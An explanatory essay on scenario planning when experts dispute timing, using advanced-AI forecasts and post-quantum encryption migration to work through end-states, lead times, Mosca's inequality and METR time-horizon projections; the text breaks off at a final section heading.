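# Scenario planning when the timing is disputed but the outcomes matter

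## What scenario planning is, and what disputed timing changes

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write down a few different futures, each coherent and possible, and check how a proposed plan would fare in every one, rather than building the plan around one expected future. Armies, oil companies, water authorities and government ministries have worked this way at various times since the 1950s. In most exercises, planners pick a year, such as 2040, and ask what the world could look like by then.

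Scenario planning is harder when people broadly agree on what may happen and how much it would matter, but disagree by decades about when. Advanced AI is the most discussed example today. Other examples are a quantum computer that can break current encryption and a sea level rise of a given amount.

### The terms, with an example

Suppose an 80-year-old woman lives alone in a house with a steep staircase. Everyone agrees that she will eventually be unable to manage the stairs, but her doctor expects this in about two years and her physiotherapist in ten. Her family could adapt the ground floor, move her in with a daughter, or put her on a care home's eighteen-month waiting list.

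A **scenario** is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners use it to test plans rather than to predict. In one scenario for this family, the mother falls next winter, before anyone has adapted the house, and goes from hospital to whichever care home has a bed. An **end-state** is the condition of the world at the end of a scenario, regardless of when it happens. Living on the ground floor of her own house with a carer visiting every morning is the same end-state in 2028 as in 2036.

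A **projection** carries a measured trend forward under stated assumptions. For example, if her walking speed keeps falling by 5% a year, she will be too slow for the stairs in about six years. A **forecast** states how probable an event is, or when someone expects it. The doctor makes a forecast when he or she puts the chance of trouble within two years at one in two. A **timeline**, as the word is now usually used in debates about AI, is a probability distribution over the date when the world crosses a stated threshold. For the stairs, the probabilities might be 10% within one year, 50% within five and 90% within fifteen.

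**Deep uncertainty** means that the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The family faces deep uncertainty if the doctor and the physiotherapist disagree about how the illness progresses, or if the children disagree about whether safety matters more than independence.

People often confuse projections, forecasts and scenarios. A projection becomes a forecast only when someone judges how likely its assumptions are to hold. Readers regularly mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast.

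The waiting list shows why the date needs to be considered separately. If the stairs become impossible in one year, a place with an eighteen-month wait will come too late. If they become impossible in ten, signing up now does little harm and leaves plenty of time to change plans. The same outcome is therefore two different scenarios for a planner, depending on when it happens. Other circumstances may differ too, since in ten years the daughter may have moved abroad and the home may have closed.

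### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" from film into planning in the 1950s, when he was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a war, so planners had no past cases from which to estimate how one would go. Kahn wrote out possible sequences of events step by step to find the points where a decision could change what followed.

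Pierre Wack and Ted Newland of the oil company Shell adapted the approach for business managers in the early 1970s. Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. Before the embargo of October 1973, his team's scenarios included one in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Scholars still argue over how much this helped Shell, but the episode made the method famous.

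Other researchers developed quantitative methods. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in the 1960s. Experts give each event on a list a probability, then estimate how much each event, if it happened, would raise or lower the chances of the others. Gordon also helped to develop trend impact analysis in the 1970s. The analyst extends a trend, then adjusts it using the probability and estimated effect of each event that could change it. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded the French school of *la prospective* in the 1950s, and Michel Godet later added formal tools. Its members instead ask which future a community wants and which actors could bring it about or block it.

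In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, proposed a method for planning under deep uncertainty. It runs candidate policies through very large numbers of computer-generated futures to find the conditions under which each policy fails. The parties do not have to agree on probabilities beforehand, which makes the method attractive for AI, where people are far from agreeing on the timing.

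### How far apart the dates for advanced AI are

The earliest of the current dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's most recent figures. The blogger Scott Alexander gave his own dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave his in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter and update forecasts, included its figure in its list of AGI questions in July 2026. The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts surveyed between 20 April and 11 May, whose answers are reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

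| Source | What has to exist | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | A "first general AI system", on a definition that includes robotics | October 2032 |
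| Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forethought (Ord) | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

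The panel's figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, meaning that most panelists come to agree that it exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the later 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians may not come from the same people. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting, and their median was 2047 on the same condition.

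Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI that replaces researchers at one company needs to do only one kind of work, whereas the panel's threshold covers every desk-based profession and sets a limit on cost, so both dates could be right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Its robotics test may delay the date until after AI can already do most remote work, but it doesn't require long-running independent action or new scientific insight. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

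Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its authors checked and revised the text.) Planners should therefore use the threshold that matters for their decision. A labour ministry needs to know when AI will actually do the work, and Alexander gives only an even chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it could do 90% of them. A security agency may have to act as soon as the capability exists.

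Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement about timing. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is to hold a broad distribution, with real probability on both the next few years and dates decades away. He thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is about the wrong question.

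Ord gives two reasons against holding a narrow range. First, the disagreement is between informed people from different fields, who bring different evidence and rules of thumb. Anyone with a narrow range must assume that the others hardly ever have better insight, which Ord considers unreasonable. Second, many of the experts hold broad distributions themselves, including those closely identified with one camp. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known author of *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

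Ord divides that distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Naming a single year also misleads the public. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though it was meant as an illustration, and Ord expects critics to say the whole concern has been discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully.

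From this he identifies two errors that he considers common in policy circles. The first is to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it will not because the experts also consider that credible. The second is to wait until the uncertainty resolves. Waiting is sensible when better information will arrive in time to use it, but Ord argues that with AI the question will probably stay open until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest measures will remain.

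A broad timeline also means that slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, so it would be a mistake to rule it out because AI might come first. Plans that depend on today's politics, however, could fail if AI arrives late. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and voters may have firm views about AI.

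### Does the evidence favour one end?

One can accept all of this and still object that some years in a broad distribution are more probable than others, and that their probabilities should change as new evidence comes in. The events of 2026 considerably strengthen this objection.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less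 than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then extrapolated several trends by simple methods. Most of the results pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but one, based on staff members' own estimates of their productivity, pointed to mid-2028. Before the METR report, Lifland's median estimate had been about 2030.

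The late end of the table looks weaker for a related reason. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. These experts gave their date for AGI six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some would presumably give an earlier date now.

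How far to move is less clear. METR considers any figure between 1.3 and 3 plausible for the overall acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the published report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so outsiders must take much of the conclusion on trust. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. However, METR says its estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks.

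The forecasters' own record in 2026 is another reason for caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters had hardly changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident. The November revision followed within three months, and such a large change in so short a time suggests that the dates could move again, in either direction.

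Even on the November figures, there is a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts will not have arrived by the end of 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails without a fallback if events take longer. This seems right, because the evidence justifies moving a good deal of probability towards the next two or three years but does not justify dropping the later dates.

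### The order of the work

Planning can begin before anyone settles the date, provided the steps come in a workable order. The planner starts with the decision: what the organisation could do, which end-states would make that choice right or wrong, and how long each measure needs before it takes effect (its lead time). The planner then gathers measured trends, followed by expert judgement on questions the trends don't cover. From these the planner chooses a scenario set, the small group of scenarios used to test the plan, and gives each scenario a weight, meaning a share of attention or resources that may differ from its probability. The planner then runs the tests to find a plan that does acceptably well across most or all of the set. The last step is to set triggers, which are values of something observable at which a prepared action or a review falls due. For example, the family with the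 steep staircase might agree that if their mother's walking speed drops below a set figure at any check-up, they will order the ground-floor bathroom that week, whichever of the two professionals turns out to be right.

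## Stating the decision, the end-states and the latest date to start

Planners start by writing down the decision: what the organisation might do, who has the authority to do it, and when that person has to choose. "Preparing for AGI" is too vague to approve or refuse. A more specific decision is whether a labour minister should request money in next spring's budget to double the number of retraining places. She could request the full amount, nothing, or only enough for the administrative groundwork that would let a later government expand the programme quickly.

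The planner then lists the end-states that would change her answer. In one, employers have dismissed a tenth of office workers within two years while other sectors are short of staff, so the retraining places fill up. In another, most office workers use AI every day but hardly anyone has lost a job, and the new places go unfilled. In a third, AI also does the jobs that people would have retrained for, so the workers who lost their jobs need income support more than courses. If the minister would do the same thing in two end-states, the planner can merge them.

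None of these descriptions contains a year. If the planner writes "in 2035", people at the meeting will argue about 2035, and someone will have to rewrite the description whenever the forecasts move. A description should also be exact enough that people who disagree about the date can agree on whether the event has happened. "A machine that breaks a 2048-bit RSA key in under 24 hours" is exact enough (an RSA key is a common type of encryption key), but "AGI" needs a definition.

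### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that "AI has arrived" can refer to. Capability exists once one system can do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when companies have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

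Years or decades can separate the stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable system might help to deploy itself. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure is weak evidence of how soon the last stage will come, since people can use a product for years before it shows up in productivity statistics.

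The decision determines which stage matters, and for a security agency that stage is capability. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Two days later, before the public could use the model, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to replace their encryption faster.

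A labour ministry can wait for measurable effects before it spends most of the money, but it has to start building the system for spending it earlier. Sarma and colleagues expect that room in the budget, retraining capacity and portable benefits will take years of legislative and administrative work. The ministry therefore has to decide separately when to build the system and when to switch it on, and the first decision comes well before the stage that matters to it.

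Confusing the stages can change the advice a government receives. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames held in 2024 where participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises cannot show whose advice was right, but they are a good reason to settle the definition before asking for recommendations.

### Working back from an end-state

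Once the end-state is clear, the planner can work backwards from it to the present, asking at each step what would have to be in place just before. The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named this method backcasting in 1982. Energy forecasts at the time mostly extrapolated from existing demand. Robinson wanted instead to compare the futures a society might choose and find out whether each was feasible and what it would require.

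Suppose a government wants its inspectors to test every leading AI model before release. The inspectors need a six-month trial run. Before the trial, they need legal access to the models, which takes 24 months of legislation and rule-making, as well as trained staff (12 months) and secure computers (15 months). These durations are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The government can pursue all three at once, so the trial can start when the slowest, legal access, is finished, and the whole measure has a lead time of 24 + 6 = 30 months. Hiring faster would not shorten it, but drafting the bill before there is a majority for it might save a year on legal access.

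The method also works for a feared end-state. For a foreign intelligence service to read a hospital's patient records in fifteen years, it must have copied the encrypted records, somebody must have built a quantum computer that can decrypt them, and the contents must still matter. Although the hospital cannot stop anyone from building the computer, it can change its encryption before it sends out more records.

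The weakness of backcasting is that it can make an unlikely path look convincing, because the group works out each step from the one after it and ends up with a story that has no gaps. If the path has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole path has about a 26% chance. Robinson could fairly reply that he was not trying to estimate likelihood, and that a government may pursue an unlikely goal if its own actions can make the goal likelier. But whoever pays for the plan still needs to know the odds. The usual remedy is to go through the finished path from the present forwards, put a rough probability on each step, and look for other routes to the same end-state.

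### Mosca's inequality

Backcasting gives the lead time, which the planner then has to compare with the time left. Encryption is the clearest example. Websites, banks and governments rely on public-key encryption, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and store it until such a machine exists. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, cites this risk as a reason to act now.

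Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to migrate to encryption that resists quantum computers, and z the number of years until an attacker has a code-breaking machine. The Global Risk Institute, which publishes Mosca's research on the subject, states the rule in words. In symbols, an organisation is already too late to protect all its data if

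x + y > z

The two periods are added because the last record under the old encryption is sent on the day the migration ends, y years from now, and must stay secret for another x years.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, its migration will take 8, and the machine arrives in 12. Secrecy and migration add up to 28 years, 16 more than the 12 available, so the hospital should have started 16 years ago. Any record sent in the past eight years will still be sensitive when the machine arrives, and the hospital can do nothing about copies an attacker already holds. Even if it starts today, it will expose another eight years of records before it finishes. Migration is still worth doing, because every year of delay exposes one more year of records.

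A construction firm's tenders need to stay secret for only one year. With the same migration time, the sum is 9, and the firm can wait three years. However, earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to the US standards institute NIST, as reported in Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If the firm needs 15 years to migrate, it is late too. Organisations tend to argue about z, but they can investigate y themselves and may well have underestimated it.

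### How uncertain the quantum date is

Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts how likely a code-breaking quantum computer was. The average answer was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts chose from broad bands of probability, so each average is a range from a cautious to an optimistic reading of their answers. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* had put the ten-year chance at about 19–34%.

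This is thin evidence for such an important number. Marin Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026) points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 to 26 in two years, that none was based in China, and that the middle band runs from 30% to 70%. If two or three people chose a different band, the average could move noticeably. The survey also asked only about RSA, although a smaller machine could probably break elliptic-curve keys.

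New research also overtook the survey almost at once. In 2019 the best estimate was that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google cut this to under one million. Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, collected the estimates that followed:

| Estimate by | Key | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
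|---|---|---|---|
| Google Quantum AI, published in August 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Iceberg Quantum, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Google's passed peer review, while Iceberg published its figures on a website without a paper. Alice & Bob assume a qubit that runs for about 100 years without one kind of error, and the best peer-reviewed measurement so far is 22 seconds. Nobody has a machine near any of these sizes. IonQ's trapped-ion design needs about 200 times as many qubits as Helios, a trapped-ion machine already in service, which has 98. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a paper on the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the best machines of 2026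 at roughly 1,000–1,200 physical qubits, counting all qubit types.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Mosca runs a quantum-security company, Ivezic runs a consultancy in the same field, and Heffernan promotes an encryption product. Their sense of urgency therefore deserves less weight, but the fall in the estimates does not depend on their claims, since the underlying papers come from several competing groups.

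### Why agencies set deadlines anyway

Most governments have set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography, although they have not settled when the threat will arrive. NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and ban them from its standards after 2035. The most sensitive American federal systems must change how they agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and change their digital signatures by the end of 2031. ITPro's *Get started on post-quantum encryption, organizations warned* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, finish the most urgent upgrades by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists 2030 for Australia and 2031 to 2035 for Canada. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have chosen 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity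 Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*.

They can do this because the decision to start hardly depends on the date. If an organisation needs five years to migrate, which is fast by past standards, and its data must stay secret for ten, some of that data will be exposed if the machine arrives within 15 years. The surveyed experts give at least a 51% chance that it will. A sceptic who halves that figure still faces a one-in-four chance of exposure. CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption* reports a Boston Consulting Group consultant's estimate that migration costs 2.5–5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Both sides should therefore start migrating if their data has any value.

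The dispute does affect how fast the migration should go. NIST published its first new standards in August 2024, and a transition of 10 to 20 years from then would end between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would therefore mean migrating about as fast as the fastest earlier transitions. Some experts now see a significant chance of a machine between 2029 and 2031, and if one arrives then, an organisation that finishes in 2035 will be years late. The cryptographer Valsorda has withdrawn his earlier advice because it allowed for time that is no longer available if the work has to end by 2029. *Quantum Horizon* concludes that a timely migration would beat "even an optimistic 2035 machine", but 2035 no longer looks especially optimistic. But Cloudflare says that 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses the new encryption, so some parts of the job can go much faster than past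 experience suggests.

Starting early is also risky, because the replacement may turn out to be weak. Anthropic said its November result had lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new standards. Researchers who assessed the result told Fortune that a practical attack was still very far off. One of them, Daniele Micciancio, noted that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with RSA, which is much easier for a quantum computer to break. The sensible response is to buy systems whose encryption can be changed again later. This is hardest with hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that some components that check whether software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase. The latest date to act on those components is therefore the day they are ordered.

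### The general calculation

The same comparison works for any measure once a timeline replaces the single number z. Let F(t) be the probability that the threshold will have been crossed within t years. A measure that starts now and has a lead time of L years takes effect before arrival with probability

1 − F(L)

For encryption, L is x + y. For Ord's book in the Forethought essay, L is five years and F(5) is about 0.2, which gives his figure of 80%. His five years run from the first plan until readers have had at least a year to act on the book. Planners often stop counting when the work is finished, which makes L too short.

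The result depends heavily on whose timeline is used in the formula. On Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026, a measure begun then and taking effect in early 2037 had a 24% chance of being ready before AI could match top experts. The chance is slightly more than 50% using Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI, and more than 80% using the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, which has a stricter threshold. The gap is narrower for short lead times. A three-year measure had a 72% chance on Kokotajlo's figures and 90% on Ord's. Even a thirteen-month measure started in December 2026 has only a 35–65% chance on the November 2026 figures from Lifland and colleagues, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

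Slow and fast measures can be compared by multiplying each one's chance of being ready in time by its value. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, a three-year measure had a 72% chance of being ready in time and a seven-year measure had a 37% chance, so the slower one had to be worth about twice as much to be the better choice. Ord thinks differences in value of this size are common, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time. He also gives a reason to favour quick work that the formula leaves out. Few people work on AI safety and governance now, and there will probably be more later, so an extra person is worth more today.

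The planner can also solve the formula for the latest date to start. Suppose a government accepts at most a 20% risk of being late. On Ord's timeline, the risk reaches 20% in five years, so a measure with a two-year lead time can wait three years, and one with a five-year lead time has to start today. An eight-year measure can no longer meet the standard, so the government has to shorten it, replace it with something quicker, or accept a higher risk.

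Two of the formula's assumptions often fail. The first is that a late measure is worthless, but a hospital that migrates late still protects its later records. If a late book kept 30% of its value, Ord's figure would rise from 80% to 86%. The second is that the timeline is fixed, which is wrong for any measure meant to slow AI development, because it would change F itself.

### Sorting AI policies by lead time

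Sarma and colleagues discuss which policies need early work but give no lead times in years. The lead times in the table are rough assumptions, except for two. The one for the testing team comes from the backcasting example. The one for the research field is based on Ord, who met the founder of AI governance ten years ago and says hundreds of people now work in it.

| Policy | Assumed lead time | Needed before |
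|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan for a dangerous capability | 6 months | Capability |
| Government team that tests models before release | 2.5 years | Capability |
| Larger unemployment insurance and retraining system | 5 years | Transformation |
| Public computing centre for research | 5 years | No particular stage |
| New research field with trained staff | 10 years | Capability |

A policy with a shorter lead time can still need to start first. If the capability arrives at the start of 2030 and large effects on jobs follow five years later, the government must begin building the testing team by mid-2027 but can leave the insurance reform until 2030. If the effects follow after only one year, the reform should have begun in 2026, before work on the testing team. A labour ministry should worry at least as much about the gap between AGI and its effects on jobs as about the date of AGI.

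The research field is late in either case if the capability arrives in 2030, but it can still be worth funding in case AI takes longer. The computing centre has no deadline because Sarma and colleagues think support for research should continue whatever one believes about timing. Stopping and restarting it, they argue, is expensive.

### How a badly framed decision shows

A badly framed decision is usually obvious in the first meeting. People argue about dates, but nobody can say what they would do differently if they lost the argument. Sometimes the group would choose the same option in every end-state, so it can go ahead without scenarios for this decision. For example, most organisations can go ahead and list where they use encryption. Sometimes nobody present has the power to carry out any of the options, so the group is writing advice for someone else, who may have other choices and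 constraints.

Another sign is that the only options are "act now" and "wait". Most large measures have a cheap first part that can start early and an expensive part that can follow later, which is how the British encryption timetable works. It also helps to turn a question about the world into one about the organisation. A hospital board that asks when quantum computers will break its encryption will get a range of dates but no guidance on what to do. It could instead ask which devices bought next year will still be in use in 2040, and whether anyone can change their encryption after delivery. Its purchasing department can answer most of that within a few weeks.

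## Projecting trends, with AI 2027 as the worked case

A planner who knows how long a measure takes still needs some idea of how much time is left. Measured trends are the usual place to start, and the procedure is short:

1. Choose a quantity that somebody has measured in the same way for several years and that has some bearing on the end-state.
2. Fit a trend to the measurements.
3. Choose the value of the quantity that will stand for the end-state (the threshold).
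4. Compute the date on which the trend reaches the threshold.
5. Repeat the calculation with other growth rates and thresholds, and allow for the chance that the trend breaks.

If the quantity stands at H₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches the threshold H* after

d × log₂(H*/H₀) months

The formula is easy, but its inputs are much harder to defend, and the most widely used measure of AI progress shows why.

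### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because outsiders can learn so little from benchmark scores about what a model can do. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes.

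METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

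The term "time horizon" misleads many readers. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The model also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

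### From twelve hours to a working year

If the end-state is an AI that can take over a project that would occupy one engineer for a year, the threshold is about 2,000 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's time-horizon figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026: about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings from the 50% figure and 10.7 from the 80% figure.

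The growth rate depends on which years the analyst fits. METR (2026) revised its test suite in January and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, but 131 days for models released since 2023. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the current doubling time at four months, and Lifland estimated it at four and a half. METR's first estimate, over all models since 2019, was about seven months, which is close to the slowest rate below.

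| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| Four months | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 207 days | April 2030 | March 2032 |

The growth rate moves the date most, by 29 months in the first column. The threshold matters less, because doubling it to two working years adds only one doubling time. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which puts the crossing between October 2027 and December 2028 if the doubling time is four months.

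To turn these projections into a forecast, the planner has to assign a probability to each row and to a break in the trend. With invented weights of 30% on the fastest rate, 45% on the middle one and 25% on the slowest, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours at 50% success by the end of 2028 is 75%. If the planner also assigns a 20% chance to progress stalling before then, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours falls to 60%.

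### What the crossing date leaves out

For many decisions the second column is more relevant, because finishing only half of her year-long projects would be unacceptable for an engineer. Even 80% may be too low where a failure is serious or hard to notice. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, which is plausible because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. But horizons at higher reliability start much lower, so they would still reach a given length later.

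The tasks also differ from most paid work in that they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results a computer can check. People doing them know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when somebody judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed widely, so a planner concerned with nurses or tax inspectors should not use the figure for software.

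The extrapolation also extends far beyond the reliable data. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used until this autumn, and the threshold in the example is 125 times longer. Opus 4.6 was already close to that 16-hour limit. It solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained to show where its ability ended. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein publicly warned about how noisy the result was.

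Changing the test suite can also shift the projected date. When METR moved to the new suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Although the models had not changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which over 7.4 doublings brings the crossing forward by about eight months.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler problem with METR's curve, which assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes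 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to the years when models were crossing that easier range will be too steep for later years. The latest models are well beyond 30 minutes, so fitting a rate only to them avoids the problem but leaves very few data points.

### Newer measurements

METR replaced part of the old suite on 20 November. The new report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them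 to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This affects the choice of threshold more than the growth rate. The horizon is a reasonable guide if the end-state is an AI that writes software to a specification. Running a research programme also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and the coding trend contains little information about that. A planner could run a separate projection for each kind of work and use the later date if the end-state requires both.

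Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the METR curve with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Real work is messier, and the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter. The length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

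Naam's data are closer to the end-state than any benchmark, and the slow growth is hard to dismiss. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. He also had little usable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. His result is a good reason to keep the 207-day row in the table, but not to remove the other two.

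### Which signals RAND trusts

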